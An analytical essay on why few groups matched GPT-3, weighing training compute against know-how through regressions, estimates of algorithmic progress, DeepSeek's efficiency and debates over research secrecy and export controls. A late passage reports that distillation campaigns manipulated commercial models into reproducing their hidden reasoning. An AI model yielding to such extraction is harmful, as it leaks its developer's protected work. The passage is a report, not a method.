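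Cottier's list includes only models that their developers made public, and it omits some of those, including Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model and Luminous-supreme, a 70-billion-parameter model from the German company Aleph Alpha. *Compute-intensive models* dates Luminous-supreme to August 2022. The database reports that the model was trained for about 839,000 A100-hours, which at 30% utilization is 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 90% of GPT-3's total. Intelligence agencies could have trained similar models in secret, though Cottier knew of none.

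Failed attempts are even harder to find. Cottier asked Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, who was well placed to know, about other attempts to copy GPT-3. Leahy named a 13-billion-parameter model from the Russian bank Sber and a 6.8-billion-parameter Japanese model, both far too small to match GPT-3.

Gaps in the public record probably make compute look more important than it was. A group that runs short of chips can still publish a smaller model and explain why it stopped there, as EleutherAI did. A company that rents a thousand GPUs and fails to train a working model has little reason to tell anyone. We know about BigScience's failed 104-billion-parameter trial runs because the project worked in public and later succeeded. If similar failures happened inside companies, the record understates how often a lack of know-how was the problem.

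### A compute test favours a compute explanation

Cottier's definition of a GPT-3-like model also biases the comparison toward compute as the larger barrier. Because of the 10^23 FLOP minimum, a group without a lot of compute could not be on the list, however clever its methods. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the part of the study that defines the term, calls training compute a flawed proxy for how powerful a model is.

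Know-how looks more important if matching GPT-3 means performing as well. OPT-175B and BLOOM both took at least as much compute as GPT-3, but Yang's *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* counts both as failures because they did not match the results in the GPT-3 paper. Yang's slides, *GPT-3/ChatGPT*, suggest that the causes lay in the training text and in how the teams ran the training. For example, OpenAI had used a classifier to filter out poor web pages, but the developers of OPT-175B and BLOOM had not.

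The GPT-3 paper describes that classifier, so secrecy does not explain why the other teams didn't use one. Yang's explanation is hard to test because the models differed in many ways. BLOOM, for instance, was trained on 46 languages, which left less of its training for English. But if Yang is even partly right, the $660,000 estimate for unprocessed text leaves out the part of the data work that mattered most.

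### DeepMind and Google needed convincing

Cottier's conclusion about DeepMind and Google, the two rivals with the most resources, differs from the overall ranking. According to the summary for Rethink Priorities, they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and the benefits of scale so predictable. They already had the engineers, the text and the computing power. By a rough estimate in *Compute-intensive models*, DeepMind used 3.41 × 10^23 FLOP to train its Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017, slightly more than GPT-3 took three years later.

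Cottier's list of what helped followers most also fits this conclusion. It ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, ahead of donated compute and open-source tools. Publicity does not provide chips or engineering skill, so it could only speed up a company that had them, or could get them, and had not yet decided to use them to match GPT-3.

Research insights rank low in Cottier's list because they were a small barrier in 2021, when OpenAI and others had already shared most of them. The cases therefore show how hard it was to get compute when little was secret, so the ranking can't be used to judge how large a barrier secrecy would have been.

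### Who could match GPT-3, and who did

Access to compute largely determined which skilled groups could match GPT-3. This explanation fits all three groups studied here, EleutherAI, BigScience and the Tsinghua group, better than any other. However, the evidence comes from only these three, and sponsors presumably chose them partly for their skill.

Compute did not determine which of the organisations that could afford GPT-3 built a similar model. In the essay *Scaling hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern points out that GPT-3 was expensive for a deep learning project but cheap by the standards of scientific, commercial, military or government budgets. Cottier guessed that at least thousands of companies and most countries could afford the compute. Only about a dozen organisations had trained such a model by the autumn of 2022.

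Some of the other companies must have lacked engineers. Many more probably saw no reason to spend millions of dollars on a language model, especially once they could pay to use OpenAI's. The published record can't show how many belonged to each group, because companies rarely announce a decision not to build something.

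## Do later models show compute mattering more than know-how?

GPT-3 had too few rivals to separate the effects of compute and know-how statistically, but later models are numerous enough to try. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attributed 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier (the best models of the time) to training compute. Below the frontier, know-how made a much larger difference.

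### How the regression works

Mertens and colleagues measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions, and adjusted the scores for guessing. They calculated training compute with the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, then fitted this equation:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

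The left side of the equation is the log-odds of the score. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1 and 88% has 2. Log-odds suit test results because scores rise slowly near 0% and 100% and faster in between. Ten times as much compute would raise a model's score from 50% to 69% under this equation.

Mertens and colleagues divided the data into three periods of nine to twelve months. The period effect is the same for every developer, so it captures improvements that spread through the field. The developer effect is a fixed amount for each of ten major developers, measured against a group of small ones, and the model effect is whatever remains.

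Each effect converts into the amount of extra compute that would have raised the score equally:

compute multiplier = 10^(effect / 0.789)

Microsoft's developer effect is 1.407, which means a small developer would have needed about 61 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same score. The effect of the last period is 0.692, which means improvements shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for release period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

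Compute varied even more, with a model at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. Compute explains 32% of the variation in log-odds among all 809 models and 45% among those from major developers. Developer effects explain 14% to 34%, depending on the sample.

### How much did compute contribute at the frontier?

The figure of 80% to 90% comes from a separate calculation comparing the highest-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B (30.2%) and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (84.6%). The table divides the gain in log-odds from the first model to the second among the parts of the equation. It does the same for Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B, which had similar scores but very different amounts of compute.

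| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute rose by a factor of about 5,000, or 10^3.7, between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Multiplying 3.7 by 0.789 gives 2.9, which is more than the whole gain. The −1.3 means GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than Llama 2 70B, unless its real compute was lower than the estimate.

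Mertens and colleagues also express compute as a share of each model's performance, 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the starting point from which compute is counted. The published figures are consistent with a starting point of about 10^18 FLOP, and starting from 10^22 FLOP would reduce them to 52% and 81%. The gains in the table are a better guide because they don't depend on a starting point.

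These figures depend on the slope of 0.789, which may be too steep for frontier models. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of only 0.467 for the larger half of the major developers' models. With the results for those 61 models, compute would account for 1.7 of the gain between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Shared progress would add 0.8 and the difference between the two developers 0.7, so together these two forms of know-how would have contributed almost as much as compute.

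### Matching an old result takes much less compute

Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute (10^21.4 FLOP instead of 10^23.1). Shared progress and the developer's own methods contributed about equally to this reduction (see table). When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, they found that the compute needed to reach this level fell by a factor of about 8,000.

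The frontier comparison is more relevant to GPT-3's rivals in 2021, because GPT-3 was then one of the best models available. Later followers were in a different position. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU.

Some of this saving comes from larger models whose compute the figures leave out. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated and needed 3% as much compute. Nvidia likewise made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it. The 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the retraining, on roughly 100 billion tokens. A developer without a large model to start from could not have repeated this with so little compute.

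### What the developer effects can't show

A developer effect covers everything that makes one company's models better than another's at the same compute, including training data, skilled engineers and secret methods. The regression can't separate these, but data may be the largest part. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public datasets and public training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, so the balance could differ for large models.

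The estimates for the leading closed developers are too uncertain to be useful. OpenAI's multiplier is about 10, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 550. Mertens and colleagues had only estimates of these companies' parameter and token counts, mostly from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks language models. Any error in a model's estimated compute also appears as a difference in efficiency, which probably inflates the 41-fold spread within developers.

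The 809 models are also less varied than they may appear, because 770 of them are versions of only 211 base models, many fine-tuned by other people. The results depend on the test, too. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 11 instead of 7.5, and the spread within developers was 186-fold.

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute used while answering. When they included these models, compute remained the largest factor in progress at the frontier but accounted for less of it.

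### Did algorithms drive recent progress?

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped to discover the scaling laws, takes nearly the opposite view of recent progress. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took far less. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5, a much weaker model from early 2025, took 40 times 10^26 FLOP.

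The comparison is uncertain because public estimates of training compute have often been too high for Anthropic's models and may also be too high for GPT-4.5. Anthropic also gave an upper limit for "most" models but no individual figures. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest Claude models could have exceeded that limit.

Kaplan's evidence includes models that improved without a lower pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, gives figures for several models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 149, while GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite having a lower pretraining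 loss than o3.

Much of this improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. This is a better method, but it also uses compute. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, has said that the 10^26 FLOP limit includes this stage, so extra training compute does not explain how models below the limit got so good.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress over time with public data. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and related it to training compute:

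capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share nearly the same recipe, so compute explains most of the differences between them. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

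e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The result is very uncertain, with a range of 1 to 50, mainly because the three generations gave different values of k.

Frontier capability grew by 0.55 units a year in total. At the central estimate, better algorithms and data therefore accounted for 54% of the growth and compute for the rest. An earlier study of text prediction, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that algorithms contributed less than compute over the preceding decade.

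Other estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. Its estimate is high because these models combine shared progress with the best developers' private methods and, often, distillation. The table's figure for Mertens and colleagues is their 7.5-fold gain annualized over about 1.6 years, the time between the midpoints of their first and last periods.

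| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All stages of training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach an existing level | 16-fold to 60-fold |

### Why the results seem to conflict

Part of the conflict arises because explaining why one developer is ahead is different from explaining how the whole field improves. Developers working at the same time can use the same published methods, so compute and private know-how explain more of the gap between them. Over several years, though, shared improvements add up and make everyone's compute go further. Algorithms can therefore drive much of the field's progress even if compute decides who leads it. Compute and private know-how matter more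 in the case of GPT-3's rivals because they had to catch up within a year or two, using roughly the methods OpenAI had used.

Most of the remaining conflict with Ho and colleagues comes from Mertens and colleagues' starting point. Llama 2 70B had the highest score in the first period of their data, but OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger and larger model, in March 2023. Measured from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, frontier compute appears to have grown 5,000-fold in about 1.6 years. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI found for the largest language models, it would have grown only 13-fold.

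With that more typical growth, the two studies nearly agree. Compute grows 5-fold a year and shared efficiency 3.5-fold, and each adds to log-odds in proportion to its logarithm:

log₁₀(5) / (log₁₀(5) + log₁₀(3.5)) ≈ 0.56

Compute then accounts for 56% of the progress, compared with 46% in Ho and colleagues' estimate. Given the uncertainty in both studies, the difference means little.

Kaplan's claim that algorithms dominated is stronger than either result, but it covers a later period, when reasoning models became the most capable. Kaplan can also see Anthropic's real compute figures, while outside researchers have to guess them and so can't check the claim.

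### New methods work better with more compute

Experiments suggest that the proportion of compute a better method saves varies with scale, although dividing progress between compute and algorithms assumes it is constant. An earlier estimate put the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations of that period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten.

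Much of the missing gain appeared when they increased compute. They compared the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, with the older LSTM design. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending these trends to 10^23 FLOP, the minimum for a GPT-3-like model, gives a total efficiency gain of over 20,000 times. This is a long extrapolation, because none of their experiments used more than 10^18 FLOP.

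If the trend holds, the same published idea helps a developer with a large cluster far more than one with a small cluster. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made frontier developers tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers gained little more from them than from better hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme case, a model in which better algorithms stop helping once a developer lacks the training compute to exploit them. The paper uses this model to show why better algorithms alone might not produce large advances.

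Mertens and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their data by allowing the benefit of extra compute to change over time. The slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change.

When methods depend on scale, growth in compute can be mistaken for algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^25 the next. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient. At the first year's compute, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson thinks the error is small when companies compare successive models. It would be much larger over a decade in which compute grew a millionfold.

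### Finding new methods takes compute as well

Researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work, because testing them properly takes large runs. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI adds that training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time at GPT-2's size, but became important for much larger models.

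The Chinchilla result is an example from the period when other labs were building rivals to GPT-3. DeepMind had to train more than 400 models to find it, and EleutherAI could not have done the same.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for the relationship:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

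By this formula, a company that doubles its research compute without adding researchers makes progress about 37% faster. Doubling only the researchers makes progress about 46% faster, and doubling both doubles the rate. The exponents are assumptions taken from an earlier model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, so they don't show which input matters more. But the formula illustrates why a company gains little from adding only one input.

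Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic needs it for experiments, generating training text, and reinforcement learning. Even when a final training run is modest in size, working out how to do it can therefore take a large amount of compute.

### DeepSeek did more with fewer chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that faced American limits on chip exports, is the best-known case of know-how making up for hardware. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, is sparse. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

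6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about ten times as much compute as training GPT-3. DeepSeek reported that the run took less than two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. V3 scored 73.2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 84.6% for GPT-4.5, whose estimated compute was about 1,200 times as high.

Mertens and colleagues nevertheless found DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficient as a small developer and about half as efficient as Meta. Their figure for V3's compute, 10^25.8 FLOP, appears to be 18 times too high. The usual rule for estimating compute gives this figure when applied to all 671 billion parameters, including those the model does not use for a given token. Even with this error, DeepSeek is about seven times as efficient as Meta in their results for larger models alone.

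The error also weakens one of their checks on the frontier result. They repeated the calculation without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates to avoid relying on guesses about closed models, which left V3 as the best model. They again concluded that compute was the main source of progress. But the contributions they list add up to 1.2, while their stated total is 2.5 and the two models' scores imply a gain of 1.8. V3's corrected compute is only about four times that of Llama 2 70B. At the same slope of 0.789, compute would explain 0.5 of the 1.8, or roughly a quarter, so better methods and data mattered more than compute in this comparison.

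DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months of its release, using less training compute. Epoch AI finds this less surprising if the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year. DeepSeek may also have used distillation, though Epoch AI cites researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation only partly explains how Chinese developers keep up.

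DeepSeek also had plenty of chips by the standards of 2021. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had already built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s. The reported cost of V3 excludes earlier research and experiments, and the final training run alone used 21 times as many GPUs as EleutherAI had for GPT-NeoX-20B, all of them faster.

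## Would keeping research secret have slowed the rivals?

OpenAI could have revealed much less about GPT-3. How much this would have slowed its rivals depends on what it left out. The table lists four things it could have kept secret, with Cottier's estimates of how much each mattered and 90% intervals in brackets.

| What OpenAI could guard | What it did | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| That GPT-3 existed | Announced it in May 2020 | Without the papers, another group would have taken about 6 months longer to find the result (1 to 18) |
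| That scaling works, so a much larger model gains useful new abilities | Published the scaling laws in January 2020 and GPT-3's results in May | Included in the 6 months |
| The method | Published most of it | Knowing the training settings saves a follower about 8% of its total compute (1% to 20%) |
| The engineering tools | Kept them private | Publishing the code would have saved EleutherAI about 2 months (1 to 6) and Meta about 2 weeks (1 to 6) |

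Announcing GPT-3 would have revealed the finding about scale even if OpenAI had withheld the details. Anyone who knew that GPT-3 was far larger than GPT-2 and could do new tasks without fine-tuning could guess that its size explained the new ability and that a similar project might be worth the money. Leaving out the parameter count would not have hidden much, because Microsoft had just announced that it had built OpenAI a machine with 10,000 GPUs.

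The GPT-3 paper drew little public attention. OpenAI worded it to avoid hype and published no blog post with it. According to Shevlane, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their later peak for about six weeks, then shot up in mid-July 2020, when people with early access to OpenAI's online service posted examples on Twitter. The most popular posts showed GPT-3 writing working software. Selling access to a model therefore reveals what it can do, even if the company publishes no paper.

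OpenAI had withheld the model because it assumed that compute was the hardest part to reproduce and that the papers contained little that was new. Shevlane reports that some researchers worried about AI risk thought OpenAI had this backwards and that the paper was the dangerous part, because it showed onlookers how much they could gain from scale.

Keeping the method secret would probably have made less difference. GPT-3's architecture was nearly the same as GPT-2's, which OpenAI had already published. Cottier estimates that knowing GPT-3's settings saved about $440,000 ($68,000 to $1.6 million), a small sum for a company that could afford the rest of the project.

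Not having OpenAI's engineering tools slowed EleutherAI more than Meta because Meta had a larger and more experienced staff. But Nvidia filled much of the gap when it published its own method in April 2021, and OpenAI had no way to prevent that. Nvidia sells the GPUs, so it gains when more people can train large models on them.

### How long would rivals have taken without the papers?

Cottier's six-month estimate is best read as a delay to work already under way. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Without the paper, a six-month delay would have moved that to June 2021. Cottier also describes the estimate as the time another group would have needed to discover the result. Counted from May 2020, those six months would have ended in November 2020, a month before DeepMind finished Gopher even with the paper's help. That makes little sense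 if the paper sped DeepMind up.

The evidence for this estimate is thin. Cottier started from the calculation that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than expected, a figure that depends heavily on Cottier's own weights. Cottier then lowered it by judgement, partly because Iulia Turc had not found GPT-3 surprising and interest in large language models had been growing since 2018. The interval is wide because Cottier knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans at the time.

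The timing of rivals' announcements suggests that the papers mattered. Cottier found that nobody announced a comparable model for a year after GPT-3, although such a project takes only a few months. Cottier infers that most rivals started after reading about GPT-3. But the lack of announcements doesn't prove that no rival had a comparable model, since DeepMind kept a finished Gopher private for five of those twelve months.

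The six-month figure also applies only to the first group to find the result. Secrecy at one laboratory would have delayed later groups much longer if the next laboratory to succeed had also kept quiet. If DeepMind had finished Gopher in June 2021 and again waited a year to publish, Naver, AI21 and Meta might have heard nothing until the middle of 2022.

### How long did OpenAI and DeepMind hold their papers back?

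OpenAI and DeepMind both delayed publication. Cottier estimates the delay at about four months for the GPT-3 paper and about nine months for the Gopher paper.

There is good evidence that OpenAI delayed publishing the GPT-3 paper, but the length of the delay is uncertain. A staff member told Shevlane "We delayed the paper", and presented this as something OpenAI could do about the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The same person added that a delay of months "doesn't really count". Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that training ended in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out, and allows three months for testing and writing, which leaves a delay of four months.

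The dates for Gopher are firmer, because DeepMind reported when it trained the model, which was a year before the paper came out. The three months allowed for writing are again uncertain. Meta took four months to publish its paper after training OPT-175B. Allowing four months instead of three shortens the delays to three months for GPT-3 and eight for Gopher.

DeepMind's reasons are also uncertain. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that DeepMind withheld Gopher's code, training text and weights to limit the spread of things that could cause harm. Cottier supposes that DeepMind delayed the paper for the same reason, but Irving's explanation did not cover the timing.

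Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed the rivals significantly. This is doubtful for GPT-3, because DeepMind had already begun building larger language models after Irving's move from OpenAI, and Naver could not have received its supercomputer before Nvidia had one to sell. The claim is more plausible for Gopher, because a Gopher paper in March 2021 would have reached Meta well before it began training OPT-175B and would have shown what a different mix of training text could achieve.

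### Which rivals does a secret method slow?

A simple model helps to answer this. A rival matches GPT-3 when

compute × efficiency ≥ threshold

The left side is the rival's effective compute, with compute limited to what it can afford for its final run.

Suppose a secret triples efficiency, about what DeepMind's Chinchilla result was worth. Matching GPT-3 then costs $1 million for a rival that knows the secret and $3 million for one that doesn't. Suppose also that the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years. A rival that can't afford the run today has to wait for cheaper chips:

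years of waiting = 2 × log₂(cost / budget)

| Rival's budget | Wait if it knows the secret | Wait if it doesn't | Delay from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | none | none | none, but it spends $2 million more |
| $2 million | none | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| $1 million | none | 3.2 years | 3.2 years |
| $300,000 | 3.5 years | 6.6 years | 3.2 years |

Secrecy would make the rich rival spend more money but would not delay it. It would hurt the rival with $1 million most, because that rival could otherwise have started at once. In theory, the rival with $300,000 would lose just as many years, but it would have been three and a half years late even without secrecy, and the secret might well be public by then.

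Keeping an efficiency technique secret lengthens training for developers with their own clusters. Naver's 1,024 GPUs would have needed 57 days to perform GPT-3's training operations, or 19 days with a technique that made training three times as efficient. EleutherAI's 96 GPUs would have needed 433 days, or 144 with the same technique. Not knowing it would have delayed Naver by about five weeks and EleutherAI by more than nine months.

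The wait for cheaper chips is an upper limit, because methods improve too. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, note that between 2012 and 2023 the compute a language model needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Combined with chips whose value for money doubles every 24 months, the yearly fall in cost is

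2^(12/8) × 2^(12/24) = 4-fold

At that rate, the rival with $1 million catches up in about 10 months instead of 38, but only if it learns about the new methods or finds them itself. A single developer that keeps its research secret therefore holds its lead for less than a year if everyone else publishes, and for up to three years if nobody does.

The model also assumes that a rival's budget is fixed, but DeepMind and Google could have spent more in 2020. They had the chips and only needed to be convinced that scaling works. That finding persuades a rich company to increase its budget rather than making its training more efficient. Hiding it therefore mainly holds back rich rivals, unlike hiding a more efficient method, which mainly hurts poor ones.

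### Secrets that compute can't replace

A developer cannot make up for every missing secret with more compute. According to the error formula in DeepMind's Chinchilla study, a developer with only GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens could lower the predicted error from 2.00 to no less than 1.94, however large it made the model.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for secrecy in the 2024 essay *lock down the labs*. He wrote that developers were running out of text to train on, and that a larger cluster would not get them past this "data wall". They would need a new method, perhaps based on reinforcement learning or model-generated text. He concluded that China would remain stuck if American companies kept that method secret.

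Reinforcement learning did become central to progress, as OpenAI's reasoning models showed. But OpenAI's advantage was brief, since DeepSeek came close to matching its o1 model within months. A secret can therefore be hard to keep even when compute can't replace it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and copy. A small change to the training procedure, by contrast, may leave no visible trace in the finished model.

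### How do secrets spread today?

An unpublished method can give its owner an advantage for anywhere from weeks to years, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who do not estimate how long the advantage typically lasts. They consulted 20 experts and compiled 44 ways an outsider could obtain a developer's methods. The experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much in casual conversation, at conferences or at parties. They judged former employees a risk even when whoever wants the information has little money or skill.

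Companies can't easily use the courts to stop departing staff from taking know-how to a rival. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over trade secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken with them. A federal judge dismissed the case on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former engineer to take secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had already revised its complaint once and that the judge did not let it try again. The ruling leaves open whether the engineers took useful knowledge to OpenAI, but it shows that a company has to connect the new employer to the secret, which is difficult when the knowledge is in someone's head.

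The law also protects only some kinds of secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a trade secret must have economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. Information that outsiders can readily work out does not qualify. OpenAI's training software could qualify, but the fact that scaling works could not once OpenAI had announced GPT-3.

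Theft has become better documented. In 2022 Cottier knew of no theft of a GPT-3-like model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies, and that there are probably many more cases the public does not know about. In one case, according to Aschenbrenner, US authorities arrested a Chinese national for stealing AI code from Google in 2022 and 2023.

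A rival can also train on the outputs of another company's models without learning its methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the working that users do not normally see. The people behind it manipulated the models into reproducing that reasoning and did not break into any database.

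Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation that month. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies conclude that distillation greatly shortened development and reduced costs, but their summary gives no figures for either. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse. Large-scale copying of outputs clearly takes place, but it is unclear how many months it saves.

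In the threshold model, distillation raises a rival's efficiency even though the rival never learns the developer's methods, so keeping those methods secret doesn't prevent it. The developer has to restrict who can use the model or hide the most informative parts of its output. Distillation is still limited, because a rival can use outputs to help copy the current model without learning how to build the next one.

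Independent rediscovery is the hardest route to measure. When two companies arrive at similar methods, outsiders can rarely tell whether the second worked them out itself, hired someone who knew them or copied the first company's outputs. For example, DeepSeek published its own account of how it trained its reasoning model R1, while the NSA, CISA and FBI say it used outputs from American models, and both could be true.

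### Limit the chips or guard the ideas?

One argument for limiting compute first is that chips are easier to control than ideas. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so a government can restrict their sale, as the United States did with A100s in 2022. An important idea, however, may be passed on in one short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it, although a thief without them could sell it to someone who has them.

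Limits on chips become less effective over time. If methods improve threefold a year, a rival that can get only a tenth of the leader's compute will match the leader's present model in about two years. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, another RAND study, Sytsma (2026) similarly concludes that export controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently.

Aschenbrenner argues that guarding ideas is more urgent. He estimates that export controls perhaps triple the cost of compute for Chinese developers, while American companies leak methods worth as much. In the threshold model, these two effects would cancel out. He also argues that methods need protection years before the weights of finished models do, because companies are already developing the methods that much more powerful models will depend on.

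The essay estimates that these secrets are as valuable as having 10 to 100 times more compute, which is optimistic. The estimate assumes that methods improve about threefold a year, so a tenfold advantage would require two years of progress that no rival learned about or rediscovered, and a hundredfold advantage would require four. DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests that leads of this size are hard to keep.

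Aschenbrenner offers a reason to think that secrecy can work. Quantitative trading firms keep their edge even though an employee could give away the essentials in an hour. Perhaps only dozens of people at an AI company need the details of a given breakthrough. The company could vet and monitor those people and keep the details from everyone else. This might slow its research by 10%, which would put it at a disadvantage if its competitors did not do the same. Aschenbrenner argues that the country would still gain, because protecting its lead from theft is worth slightly slower progress.

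The cost could be much higher than 10%, depending on whom the company wants to keep out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection. The lowest two consist mostly of good security practice. The third, meant to stop organised criminals and disloyal employees, starts to hinder research. At the fourth, a training-data researcher who wants to know how the training recipe responds to different data would receive only an edited summary, after two people had approved it. The fifth, meant to stop the most capable states, bans remote work on sensitive methods, restricts travel and includes living quarters on site. The experts generally agreed that the strictest measures would be costly but disagreed about whether they would be worth it.

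Secrecy inside a company may also make its models less safe. *AI Integrity* (2026), on preventing attackers from planting hidden behaviour in AI systems, supports protecting the methods companies use to filter training data. But it warns that dividing up information reduces productivity and could leave a company with worse filters. It also describes the field of protecting algorithmic secrets as significantly underdeveloped.

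Supporters of open publication argue that secrecy wastes effort and keeps out people who could find problems. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes an older argument from legal scholars that trade secrecy slows innovation because companies unknowingly duplicate each other's projects. GPT-3's rivals are a likely example, since several of them could have used much less compute if the Chinchilla paper had come out earlier.

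Safety is the other main reason for openness. Meta argued when it released OPT-175B that restricted access to large models had held back work on their bias, toxicity and unreliability. BigScience gave similar reasons for releasing BLOOM, and EleutherAI hoped that outsiders would use its model for safety research. These arguments are strongest for giving access to finished models and sharing findings about their faults. They are weaker for publishing cheaper training methods, which help every developer that has chips, including careless ones.

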